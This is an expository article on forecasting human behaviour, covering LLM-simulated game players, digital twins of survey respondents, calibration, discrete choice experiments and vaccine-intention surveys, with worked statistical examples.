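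Describing people with a full profile rather than a single trait made the simulation clearly worse in bargaining, and in the other two games the difference could be due to chance. Some traits that sound relevant, such as a habit of making promises in public goods games, made the simulation worse than no description at all. Na and colleagues could largely predict which traits these would be, because the ranking of traits in the learning data had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.89 with their ranking under the new rules.

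All three datasets appeared after the models' stated training cutoff, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the results. But the zero point of the score is easy to beat, and the main comparison does not test any of its seven descriptions against a persistence baseline, which here would be the distribution of outcomes in the old games.

### Right overall and wrong for each rule

The money-request result has a more serious weakness. Na and colleagues calculated that score after pooling all versions with the same type of bonus rule. If people asked for 19 in one version and 12 in another, and the simulation swapped the two, the pooled distribution would match perfectly even though both predictions were wrong. When Na and colleagues scored each simulated request against what people chose in that version, the model did better with no profile than with either the leading trait or the full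 profile.

The second way of scoring is the relevant one for predicting what a rule change will do. The trait helped the model produce a realistic mix of requests, but may have made it less responsive to the details that distinguish one version from another. Na and colleagues avoided this form of the pooling problem in public goods games by comparing outcomes within each exact set of rules. Their results are better evidence that a trait can remain useful when the rules change, though the 250 test games covered 40 sets of rules, or about six games for each.

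### Profiles from another game

Na and colleagues also used profiles from one kind of game to simulate another. Profiles from public goods and bargaining games improved the simulation of money request games. But the leading trait from money request games lowered the public goods score from −1.0 to −68.0, and adding a second trait raised it only to −43.4. No profile from another game made a clear difference to bargaining.

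They suggest that the amount of evidence behind a profile may explain the pattern. Repeated games and negotiations reveal a lot about a person, but a money-request profile is based on one number. The content of the trait may matter as well. A simulated player told to care about payoffs has a reason to keep her money in a public goods game, where contributing helps the others more than herself. Real players often contribute anyway, so a simulation of payoff-sensitive players could easily be further from human behaviour than random play.

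Which traits are useful also depends partly on the language model. When Na and colleagues repeated the work with other models, short profiles still gave lower estimated errors than no profile, but the selected traits were different. A team that moves to a newer model would therefore have to select the traits again, even if the people and the game stayed the same.

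## Language models as survey respondents: do their answers change with the date?

Na and colleagues gave a language model one or two traits for each simulated player. A digital twin is more specific, because the model is given one real person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. A researcher who had surveyed people once could use twins to learn what they would say next year without asking them again, but only if the twins' answers changed over time as people's do. In one test on a panel of Americans during the pandemic, telling the models the date made almost no difference to their accuracy, though this could have several explanations.

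### Building and scoring a twin

A twin is a language model told to answer as a particular person would, and it needs no further training. The researcher takes the person's completed questionnaire and sets some of the questions aside. She puts the remaining questions and answers in the model's instructions as text, usually with facts such as age and education. She then asks the model to answer the questions she set aside as that person would, and compares its answers with the ones the person gave.

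Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, scored twins in three main ways:

- *Accuracy* is how close the twin's answers are to the person's. On a rating scale, a common score for one answer is 1 − |twin − person| / (length of the scale).
- *Item-level correlation* is calculated for one question across many people. It is high if the people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers.
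- *Profile correlation* is calculated for one person across many questions. It is high if the twin gives its higher answers to the same questions as the person.

In the example below, three people answer three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Their twins' answers are in brackets.

| | Worry about money | Anger at neighbours | Worry about the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 (62) | 10 (22) | 80 (92) |
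| Ben | 60 (60) | 20 (20) | 90 (90) |
| Cleo | 70 (58) | 30 (18) | 100 (88) |

The twins' answers are wrong by 8 points on average, so their accuracy is 92%. Each twin's answers rank the three questions in the same order as its person's answers, which gives a profile correlation of 1. The twins' average answer to each question also matches the people's average. But Ana is the least worried and least angry of the three people, while her twin's answers show the most worry and anger of the three twins. The item-level correlation is −1 for every question, and anyone who used these twins to find the most worried person would wrongly choose Ana.

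High accuracy is also easier to achieve than it sounds. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always answers 50 is wrong by 25 points on average, which counts as 75% accuracy. Some researchers therefore compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe in *This human study did not involve human subjects*.

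The same gap between measures appears in real data. Zhang and Ma built twins of 2,058 Americans and gave the twins 17 tasks, most of them classic tests of judgement. Accuracy for the six models ranged from 68% to 72%, but most item-level correlations were below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

A language model given a description of a person and asked to answer as their "twin" can draw on facts that the person did not know. In one task, people estimated the number of African countries after seeing either a low or a high number. Those shown the low number estimated 26 on average, and those shown the high number estimated 48. The twins based on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in almost every case, whichever number they were shown. The description of the person did not stop the model from using what it had learned in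 training. The same risk arises when a twin answers questions about the past.

### Sixteen waves of a pandemic panel

To study the effect of time, Zhang and Ma used COVID-Dynamic, a panel that surveyed Americans in 16 waves from April 2020 to January 2021. The first wave had 1,797 participants, and wave 10, on 8 August 2020, had 971. For each wave, a twin received the person's background, recorded in wave 1, and their answers in the current wave to standard questionnaires and to questions about Covid-19 and the protests. It then answered questions that were not in its instructions. In wave 10, these came from three tasks about emotions, feelings towards racial groups, and judgements of responsibility.

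| Model, wave 10 | Accuracy | Item-level correlation | Profile correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.786 | 0.368 | 0.633 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.774 | 0.325 | 0.584 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.752 | 0.317 | 0.538 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.752 | 0.274 | 0.525 |

Accuracy was mostly between 0.75 and 0.80, but the item-level correlations imply that the twins captured only about a tenth of the variation between people. Wave 10 was also the most favourable wave. When Zhang and Ma ran DeepSeek V4-Flash on all 16 waves without telling it the date, its accuracy was 0.77 in wave 10 and between 0.73 and 0.76 in the others. Some of this difference may be due to the tasks included in each wave.

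Zhang and Ma then wrote 12 versions of the wave 10 instructions, which differed only in their information about the time. Four versions referred to Covid-19, with or without the correct date, and with or without a summary of the pandemic, the economy and current events in August 2020. The other eight referred to an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". These eight had no date, the correct date, 8 August 2008 or 8 August 2079, again with or without the summary. Zhang and Ma also removed names such as Trump and Pence from the questions, because these could reveal the year. The next table shows accuracy for four of the versions without the summary.

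| Model | Covid-19, correct date | Covid-19, no date | Invented pandemic, 2008 | Invented pandemic, 2079 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.736 | 0.749 |

Across all 12 versions, accuracy varied by no more than 0.005 for three of the models and by 0.013 for gpt-oss-120b. Zhang and Ma report that gpt-oss-120b did worse with invented events and past dates. However, its average accuracy was the same, 0.744, with the real pandemic and the invented one. The two versions dated 2008 had some of its lowest scores, but the correct date alone lowered its accuracy almost as much as the year 2008 did.

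Each version also asked for the date and the main event of the time, and the models' answers usually reflected the instructions. In the version set in 2079 without the summary, all four models named the invented pandemic for all 971 participants. The results were less clear in the other invented versions. For example, when the instructions combined the invented name with the correct date and a summary of the real events, Gemma-4-31B-it named Covid-19 every time.

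The results for all 16 waves were similar. Adding the date raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4-Flash in 12 waves, but by only 0.001 on average. Adding the summary without the date lowered it in 12 waves, by an average of 0.002.

### Why the date made so little difference

Zhang and Ma conclude that the models recognised the date, but that it had little effect on their answers when they were simulating a particular person. If so, twins would be unsuitable for predicting change, because they would give the same answers for any year.

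Alternatively, people's answers to these questions may have barely changed during the pandemic, in which case the twins were right not to change theirs. Zhang and Ma also had twins of 702 participants fill in a personality questionnaire from November 2020, and the date and summary again made no clear difference. Even a perfect model would probably give this result, because personality changes little within a few months.

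Giving the models the correct date may also have added little because three of them could already infer roughly when the survey took place. Each twin had the person's answers from the same week, including those about Covid-19 and the protests. When the wave 10 instructions mentioned Covid-19 but gave neither a date nor a summary, Gemma-4-31B-it guessed the survey date to within 55 days on average, and DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus to within about 95 days. This does not explain the result for gpt-oss-120b, which did no better when given the date even though its guesses were wrong by almost five years on average.

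Accuracy is also a poor measure for choosing between these explanations, because it barely changes when everybody's answers shift in the same direction. Suppose people rate their worry on a 100-point scale, and twins are wrong by 23 points on average, an accuracy of 0.770. The twins' errors are normally distributed around zero. If everybody then becomes 5 points more worried but the twins' answers stay the same, those answers are further from the people they had underestimated and closer to most of the people they had overestimated. The average error rises by only about 0.35 points, and accuracy falls to about 0.767. A shift of 10 points would lower it to about 0.756.

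So even if people's answers had shifted by 5 points and the correct date had let a model follow the shift perfectly, its accuracy would have risen by only about 0.003. Differences of that size appear between the versions. For the same reason, a twin could change its answers by several points when told the year is 2079 and lose very little accuracy. The small differences in accuracy therefore don't show that the answers stayed the same.

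A better test would compare average answers in two waves. With 971 people whose individual answers change with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average change is about 1 point. A researcher could therefore choose a question on which people's average moved by at least 5 points between April and August. The researcher would then build every twin from April answers only and ask it the question twice, with the date given once as April and once as August. The models would be using the date correctly if the twins' average moved by about as much as people's, and missing a real change if it stayed the same. If people's average had moved by only 1 point, neither result would be very informative.

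Feelings towards racial groups would be a good subject for this test if the panel measured them before and after the protests that began in late May 2020. The Forecasting Collaborative tentatively suggested that racial attitudes changed at that time. A second score could correlate each person's change with their twin's, since the twins might match the overall shift in opinion without showing whose opinions had changed.

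Using only April answers would also turn the test into a forecast. Zhang and Ma's twins predict one part of a wave from another part of the same wave, so their test is closer to a random split than to the time splits used with health records.

### When a forecast is only recall

Even a twin built from April answers might not be making a real forecast. If the language model's training cutoff (the date of the latest text used to train it) is after August 2020, the training text may contain information about August that nobody had in April. This could include published results from the survey, polls on similar questions, or the survey data themselves, especially if researchers have put the data online, as happened with COVID-Dynamic. If the data are in the training text, the model would be at least partly reproducing the answers.

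Later accounts of the period are harder to exclude. Someone answering in August 2020 did not know who would win the November election or when a vaccine would arrive, but a model trained on later text has been exposed to both facts. This exposure can raise accuracy, for example if histories of the pandemic describe how the public mood changed, or lower it if the model attributes to people in August a view that became common only afterwards. Zhang and Ma suggest that giving a model a date may lead it to draw on these later accounts without recreating the uncertainty people faced when they answered.

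Recall can also create a false impression of temporal shift. If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and gets a share a of the others right, its accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × a.

If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of survey questions and predicts 60% of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 72%. For surveys published after its training cutoff, it has no memorised answers, so its accuracy falls to 60% even if people behave exactly as before.

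*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) reduced this risk by choosing data released after the model's cutoff. The 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, became available in October 2024, and the main model, GPT-4, had a stated cutoff of April 2023. The model predicted each person's hourly wage, home ownership, drinking and smoking from a description that included age, occupation, education, state and health. Unlike the twins above, it did not receive a long record of the person's opinions.

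Gao and colleagues expressed the value of its predictions as an equivalent sample size. Let e_LLM be the language model's average error, and e_N the average error of an ordinary algorithm trained on N people from the survey. The equivalent sample size is

N* = the smallest N for which e_N ≤ e_LLM.

If N* is 500, a researcher without a language model would need data from 500 people to predict equally well. To estimate e_N, Gao and colleagues divided the survey into blocks of N people, trained the algorithm on one block at a time and tested it on everyone else. The table gives the lowest values of N* consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

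| Outcome in 2021 | GPT-4's error | N* at least, against a penalised regression | N* at least, against a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership and smoking. But its home ownership predictions were as accurate as predictions based on the answers of at least 590 people, while its smoking predictions were possibly no better than copying one person's answer. This is probably because few people smoke. If 13% do, copying the answer of one randomly chosen person is wrong 23% of the time, but predicting that nobody smokes is wrong only 13% of the time. Gao and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern across outcomes when they tested two Llama 3 models with cutoffs in March and December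 2023.

GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised the 2021 data, because they came out after its training cutoff. But its training text could include reports on house prices and wages in 2021, because that year came before the cutoff. The test therefore makes recall of individual answers unlikely, but it does not show how well the model would predict behaviour in a year it had no text about. Home ownership is also closely linked to age, income and marriage, and text from earlier years would describe much the same links.

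The equivalent sample size could be useful for studying change over time because the comparison algorithm learns from the year being predicted, as in Ji and colleagues' study of insurance claims. Suppose a model's predictions were as accurate as those of an algorithm trained on 600 people for a year before the model's cutoff, but only 60 people for a year after it. The fall could mean either that the model could no longer rely on memorised answers or that people had begun to behave differently. If the data for both years came out after the cutoff, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

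### Change from one day to the next

People also change in response to events in their own lives. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, studied this with 300 invented employees over six working days. They gave each employee personality traits that matched published norms, and drew daily conditions at random. One language model used these to write a description of each employee and a story of each day. Other models read the same stories and rated four states at the end of each day: engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and how safe the employee felt taking risks with colleagues.

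Vaid and Whillans analysed 34 models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. In 84.3% of cases, the links between personality and average state had the same direction as in published research. The split between lasting differences among people and day-to-day changes within a person was close to human norms in 26 of the 34 models.

Vaid and Whillans measured how strongly a day's conditions affected a person's state by subtracting each employee's own averages and correlating what remained. If an employee's average engagement is 4 and it falls to 3.5 on an unusually busy day, the calculation compares the half-point drop with how much busier the day was than usual. The correlations had the right direction in 72.6% of cases but were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in research on people. A correlation of 0.05 means that the day's conditions explain 0.25% of the variation in the person's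 state, compared with 4% at a correlation of 0.20.

Gemma-2-27B, a medium-sized model, matched human day-to-day variability most closely, and larger models were not consistently more realistic. Repeated ratings of the same story were almost identical, so random noise in the ratings did not cause the weak correlations. Changing the instructions did not strengthen the correlations.

But all 34 models read stories written by a single model. If those stories barely conveyed that a day had been busy, every model would have produced weak correlations, however well it could predict people's responses. The uniform weakness fits this explanation. Having a person write some of the stories, or giving the rating models the daily conditions directly, would help show whether the stories were the problem. The benchmark also compares the models with published averages, so it cannot show whether a twin would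 follow changes in a particular person. Vaid and Whillans note that testing this would require observing real people over time.

A simulation that gets the direction of change right but its size wrong could still help a researcher decide which effects to study. It would be much less useful for forecasting how far engagement will fall after a rise in workload. If the simulated effect is a tenth of the real one, the forecast will barely differ from a persistence baseline.

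### Opinions after the cutoff

The clearest way to test whether a model can predict changes in opinion is to use one whose training ended before the period being predicted. Zhang and Ma recommend this design and cite an earlier example, a 2024 study by Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans that used language models to forecast political polarisation over Covid-19. A model accessed through a company's website is less suitable because the company may update it or let it search the internet, either of which could expose it to the answers.

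Hullman and colleagues describe other researchers' proposals to use a model to simulate past or future attitudes once it has reproduced human answers in a related setting. They object that success in one setting cannot rule out systematic errors in another. That objection applies strongly when the date changes, because the conditions that made the model accurate may have changed too. They also cite a 2025 study by Ahnert and colleagues, in which the correlation between human and simulated answers varied widely across questions about emotions and attitudes that change over time.

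Hullman and colleagues consider statistical calibration more reliable. The researcher surveys some people and simulates many more, including those she surveyed, then uses the real answers to correct the simulated ones. In a simple version,

estimated average = average of all simulated answers + average of (real − simulated) among the people surveyed.

For example, if the simulated average is 62 and people's real answers average 4 points lower than their twins', the estimate is 58. The correction removes the average error in the twins' answers if the people surveyed are representative of those simulated.

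The precision gained from twins depends on the item-level correlation r, because a twin that cannot tell people apart adds no information about how they vary. With the best weighting and an unlimited number of twins, a survey of n people is as precise as an ordinary survey of n/(1 − r²) people. At the correlation of 0.368 that Gemma-4-31B-it had in wave 10, a survey of 1,000 people plus twins would be as precise as an ordinary survey of about 1,160 people.

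Calibration also needs answers from the period being studied. Suppose the researcher calculated the correction in April. If people's average answer fell by 10 points by August and the twins' average did not change, her August estimate would be 10 points too high. Simulating more twins would not reduce this error, but a new survey of even 100 people would reveal most of it.

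## What people say and what they do: predicting stated and actual choices

A new survey can correct simulated survey answers, but it can't show whether people will do what they say. Forecasters still need surveys for new treatments, products and railways, because nobody has yet had the chance to choose them. Their main tool is the discrete choice experiment. Respondents choose between a few described options, usually about ten times, while the investigator varies attributes such as price, waiting time and risk. A model, often a form of the logit used for BART, turns the answers into coefficients and predicts the share of people who will choose each option.

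Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, explain that the usual alternative to surveying people about a new health service is asking experts, who can be wrong or biased. A pilot project would give better evidence but is slow and expensive. A survey can therefore be worth doing even if its predictions are fairly inaccurate.

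### Why answers differ from choices

Hypothetical bias is the difference between the preferences people show in hypothetical choices and those they show in real ones. One cause is that survey respondents don't have to pay for what they choose. A homeowner can choose a £9,000 heat pump on a questionnaire without giving up a holiday. Quaife and colleagues cite reviews of a related method, which asks people how much they would pay for something. In those reviews, median bias ranged from 25% to 300%.

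Respondents may also want to please the investigator or influence a decision. Someone who hopes the government will pay for a new clinic has a reason to understate what she would pay herself. Questionnaires leave out many real constraints too. A homeowner who sincerely said she preferred a heat pump may buy a gas boiler if her old boiler breaks in January and the only available plumber fits gas boilers. If the real choice comes months after the survey, she may simply have changed her mind.

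These causes don't all push in the same direction, so a forecaster can't simply reduce every survey prediction by a fixed percentage.

### Joining survey answers and real choices

If some real choices are available, a forecaster can estimate one model from both sources. The method follows from the logit formula. The spread of ε, the unrecorded part of utility, may differ between a survey and real life, because respondents may answer carelessly or, conversely, face fewer distractions. A scale factor μ allows for this:

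P(i) = e^(μV_i) / Σ_j e^(μV_j)

The variance of ε is π²/(6μ²), so choices are less random when μ is larger. With data from a single source, we can estimate only the product of μ and each coefficient. The estimated coefficients from a survey can therefore be half the size of those from real choices even if people value everything the same way in both.

To combine the sources, the forecaster sets μ to 1 for real choices and to an unknown λ for the survey. She then finds the values that maximise

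Σ_real ln P(choice; β, a) + Σ_survey ln P(choice; λβ, λγ, b).

Here β contains the coefficients of attributes found in both sources, and γ those of attributes found only in the survey. The constants for each option, a and b, can differ between the two sources.

Suppose a city plans a tram that guarantees every passenger a seat. Data on real journeys by bus and car give coefficients of −0.30 per pound and −0.06 per minute. A survey of stated choices gives −0.15 per pound, −0.03 per minute and +0.30 for the seat. Both shared coefficients are half as large in the survey, so λ is 0.5. The seat is therefore worth 0.30/0.5 = 0.60 on the scale of real choices, which is equivalent to saving £2 or ten minutes. If the tram differs from the bus only in the seat, the uncorrected survey model predicts that 57% of people choosing between them would take the tram, and the corrected model predicts 65%.

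The correction raised the forecast because the survey answers were more random than real choices, and randomness pulls predictions towards an even split. But the correction does not remove exaggeration. If respondents choose the tram partly because they approve of trams, that approval inflates the tram's constant in the model, and modellers have no real choices to correct it with until the tram opens. This limitation is serious because an unknown constant was one of the likely reasons the BART model predicted too many walkers.

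The method also assumes that one λ fits every shared attribute. If the survey's cost coefficient had been −0.05, the ratio would be one-sixth for cost but still one-half for time. Respondents would be giving too little weight to money they did not have to spend. The forecaster could take the cost coefficient from real journeys, but she would have less reason to trust the survey's results for the seat.

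### How well surveys predict health choices

Quaife and colleagues searched for health studies that compared the predictions of a choice experiment with what the same people later did. They found eight, six of which had enough data to combine. The combined results use two measures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of people who accepted the treatment or service whom the model had predicted would accept. It was 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%.
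- *Specificity* is the share of people who declined whom the model had predicted would decline. It was 34%, with an interval of 23% to 46%.

The models therefore wrongly predicted that about two-thirds of the people who declined would accept. Quaife and colleagues conclude that a prediction that someone will accept is reliable enough to help plan a service. But in their data, the models were right about 636 of 844 people, and predicting that everybody would accept would have been right about 638. Of the 700 people predicted to accept, 81% did, compared with 76% of the whole sample.

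The table, calculated from the same counts, shows how much the studies differed. One study supplies both sleep apnoea rows.

| Choice | People | Predicted to accept | Accepted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing device for sleep apnoea (CPAP) | 49 | 80% | 94% | 78% |
| Oral appliance for sleep apnoea | 51 | 73% | 96% | 73% |
| Hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn | 247 | 91% | 84% | 80% |
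| Treatment for latent tuberculosis | 204 | 87% | 75% | 82% |
| Lifestyle programme for diabetes | 54 | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Chlamydia screening | 111 | 81% | 96% | 81% |
| Health check at a pharmacy | 128 | 69% | 27% | 52% |

Only the tuberculosis model was right more often than always guessing the more common outcome would have been. That is a demanding comparison, because nobody knows beforehand which outcome will be more common. But the pharmacy survey was wrong in the kind of case where planners most need a forecast. It predicted that most people would use the service, when few wanted it.

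Planners might hope to correct such predictions with the pooled figures. If a share p of people will really accept, a survey with these error rates predicts an uptake of

q = 0.88p + 0.66(1 − p) = 0.66 + 0.22p.

The predicted uptake (q) would be 66% if nobody wanted the service and 88% if everybody did. Because that range is so narrow, an error of 1 point in q becomes an error of about 4.5 points when we solve for the share of people who want the service (p). The corrected forecast is 13% for the pharmacy check, where actual uptake was 27%, and 69% for chlamydia screening, where it was 96%. So the correction would have improved the first forecast and made the second worse.

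A later review, *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), combined ten studies and found somewhat better results, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 52%. The interval for specificity runs from 32% to 72%, so it is unclear whether surveys have become more accurate. Specificity was higher in clinical settings and with a type of logit model that allows some people's answers to be more random than others'. With only ten studies, these differences could have other causes.

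Both reviews depend on people researchers could trace. In the hepatitis B and diabetes studies, researchers had data on the real choices of only about a quarter of the survey respondents. Quaife and colleagues warn that accuracy would look too high if people who accepted were easier to follow up.

### Intentions to have a Covid-19 vaccine

Some surveys ask people directly what they intend to do, without presenting hypothetical options. In *Discrimination of a single-item scale to measure intention to have a COVID-19 vaccine*, Sim, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a panel of 1,119 adults in the United Kingdom. In January 2021, at the start of the vaccination programme, participants rated how likely they were to have the vaccine from 0 to 10. In October, after the vaccine had become available to all adults, they reported whether they had been vaccinated.

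| Intention in January 2021 | People | Vaccinated by October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 30% |
| 1–4 | 81 | 60% |
| 5 | 63 | 86% |
| 6–7 | 78 | 87% |
| 8–10 | 850 | 99.9% |

The scale ranked people very well, with an AUROC of 0.956. Sim and colleagues recommend predicting vaccination for scores of 8 or more, because this cutoff gives the highest sum of sensitivity (82%) and specificity (99%).

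That rule would have forecast uptake poorly. It predicts that 76% of people would have the vaccine, but 92% did. It is right for 83% of individuals, whereas assuming that everybody would have the vaccine is right for 92%. The most accurate dividing line was a score of 2, which would have been right for 94%, but nobody could have known this in January. A survey can therefore identify who is most likely to act and still give a misleading estimate of how many people will.

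Here the error was the opposite of the one in the pharmacy study. Almost everyone who expected to have the vaccine had it, and so did 61% of those who scored 5 or less. Sim and colleagues relied on people's own reports of vaccination, which could exaggerate the agreement between intention and action.

A Polish panel shows a similar pattern. Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022), in *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, surveyed 918 people in February 2021, before vaccination opened to ordinary citizens, and again in August. Of the 404 who had said they were willing, only 14 clearly failed to follow through. But 149 of the 289 undecided people and 48 of the 225 unwilling people got vaccinated. These counts imply that about 66% of the people whose later status was clear were vaccinated, compared with the 44% of the full sample who had said in February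 that they were willing.

### Wrong answers and changed minds

A gap between an answer and a later action can mean that the answer was wrong when the person gave it, or that something changed afterwards. Suppose the forecaster also knew what people would have done if someone had offered them the real choice on the day of the survey. The gap would then divide exactly:

later uptake − stated uptake = (real uptake on the survey day − stated uptake) + (later uptake − real uptake on the survey day)

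The first bracket is the error in what people said, and the second is the real change since then. Suppose 70% of respondents say they would accept a vaccine, but only 60% would accept it that day. Six months later, after their friends have had it without trouble, 75% accept it. The survey seems to have been wrong by 5 points, but it overstated uptake by 10 points and people's willingness then rose by 15. If the next vaccine gets a worse reception, the same survey method could be wrong by far more.

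Better questions or real payments can reduce error in the statement, but not error caused by later events. To measure the two kinds of error separately, an investigator could offer the real choice immediately to a random half of the respondents and follow up with the other half later. This was not possible in the Covid-19 surveys because most people could not yet get the vaccine.

Much of the change among the undecided Polish respondents was probably real, because someone who says she is undecided and later has the vaccine did not give a false answer. Average support for compulsory Covid-19 vaccination also rose slightly, from 4.6 to 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, while support for compulsory childhood vaccination did not change significantly. The data are not enough to tell whether the 48 people who had said no changed their minds, gave in to pressure or had never been as firm as they sounded.

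The survey was also little help in predicting which undecided people would get vaccinated. Maciuszek and colleagues asked them to rate eight reasons for hesitating, such as fear of side effects. Those who later got the vaccine had given much the same ratings as those who did not.

Some people say that their choice will depend on what happens next. *The Impact of Priority Settings at the Start of COVID-19 Mass Vaccination* reports on a survey of 13,555 people in Japan. In February 2021, 51% said they wanted to wait and see before having the vaccine. A year later, 78% of the sample had had two doses and 12% had had three. "Wait and see" is best treated as a conditional forecast. The investigator could have asked what people would do if few serious side effects appeared and what they would do if many did, then used the answers for whichever case occurred.

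### Does a longer delay widen the gap?

It seems natural that intentions should become less reliable with time, and one theory of how people value the future explains why they might. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward worth A after a delay of D days has a present value of

A/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.1. A cigarette is worth 60, and the benefit of refusing it is worth 100 but comes ten days later. A month beforehand, the cigarette has a present value of 60/4 = 15 and refusing has one of 100/5 = 20, so the smoker says she will refuse. When the moment arrives, the cigarette is worth 60 and refusing is worth 100/2 = 50, so she smokes.

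She answered truthfully, and her values of k and A never changed. In this example, she would say "refuse" at any time more than five days in advance and "smoke" at any time after that, so a survey a year ahead would be no more misleading than one a week ahead. The theory therefore does not predict that the gap between stated and actual choices widens steadily the earlier people are asked.

The available comparisons are inconclusive. The next table adds two earlier flu studies cited in *Pre-pandemic mental and physical health as predictors of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* to the British and Polish results.

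| People who intended to have a vaccine | Time until follow-up | Had the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, swine flu | 2 months | Under 10% |
| United States, seasonal flu, adults at high risk | 5 months | About 50% |
| Poland, Covid-19, clear outcome only | 6 months | 96% |
| United Kingdom, Covid-19, score of 8 or more | 9 months | 99.9% |

The gap is smallest where the delay is longest. The diseases, countries and vaccination campaigns also differed, and longer follow-up gives people more time to act, so this is not evidence that delay makes intentions more reliable. But the table does show that circumstances can matter much more than a few months of delay.

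How well stated intentions predict behaviour also depends on who is left to survey. *Predictors of COVID-19 vaccine uptake among adults in South Africa* followed people who were still unvaccinated in late 2021, only 19% of whom had the vaccine by the following March. Those who had said they wanted it as soon as possible were 27 percentage points more likely to get it than the others, which implies that fewer than half of them did. Many people who act quickly on such an intention had probably been vaccinated already, so the same answer predicted vaccination less well than it would have a year earlier, which is an example of concept shift.

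To test the effect of delay properly, researchers would ask similar people the same question and randomly assign each person a wait of a week, a month or six months before they could act. Everyone should then have the same number of days to act, so that a longer wait does not also mean more opportunities.

### Telling an AI agent what you want

People now also state preferences in written instructions to AI agents that choose on their behalf. An agent could instead learn from their past choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices, each between two lotteries, then wrote instructions for an agent that would face similar pairs, and finally made 13 new choices. One agent received only the first 13 choices and another only the instructions. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from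 Anthropic.

| Information given to the agent | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from pairs that were difficult or designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Easy pairs gave less information because nearly everyone chooses the same option. A standard model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, did about as well as the language model, at 75%.

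Ellis and Huang paid people according to one randomly selected decision, which could be their own or an agent's, so both honest choices and useful instructions could earn them money. The three-point gap is therefore not hypothetical bias in the usual sense. Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. The 73% for Claude's instructions shows that words can convey most of the information, but Claude worked that information out from people's choices, so the participants may not have had it in mind to express.

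The agent based on people's choices was more accurate for 46% of people and the one based on their instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. When asked to choose an agent, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. Ellis and Huang take this as evidence that people misjudge which method suits them. But the two agents disagreed about only a quarter of the choices, or roughly three per person. With so few disagreements, luck would often determine which agent was more accurate, and people couldn't be expected to predict that.

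We also learn little from the experiment about which source would remain useful after a change. People chose between the old and new pairs of lotteries in the same session, and Ellis and Huang designed the new pairs to resemble the old ones in structure, although six of the 13 pairs used different probabilities and two had stakes ten times as high. Instructions might do better in a less familiar setting. For example, "Never risk losing money" covers lotteries with losses, whereas 13 choices between possible gains provide no direct evidence about them. But instructions may omit whatever their writer did not think of, and both sources can become outdated. Ellis and Huang could test this by inviting the same people back a year later and offering them lotteries with possible losses.

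After a person's circumstances change, an agent may also have a record of her old choices that conflicts with her new instructions. Ellis and Huang gave agents both past choices and instructions, and looked at cases where the two favoured different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Someone who rewrote her instructions because of such a change could therefore get different results from different models.

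### General priorities and particular answers

Lotteries have only a few attributes, but an AI system's written answer can vary in many ways. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how important seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity, were to them. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

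Ratings were most strongly linked to length, which the questionnaire had not mentioned. Among answers to the same question, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rating 5.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues also measured each of the seven qualities from the text, using, for example, the density of numbers and names for factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give significantly more weight to its text measure.

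This could mean that people don't know what they value, or that the text measures were poor. Chen and colleagues therefore used other participants' opinions of each model. People who put more emphasis on a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The average effect was only 0.85 rating points for each standard deviation of priority and of the quality, but it was statistically clear. People's general statements therefore predicted their ratings to some extent, though they did not show how long an answer people wanted.

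Specific requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. However, the software used to find these requests detected only about a fifth of them, so the result mainly covers the most explicit ones.

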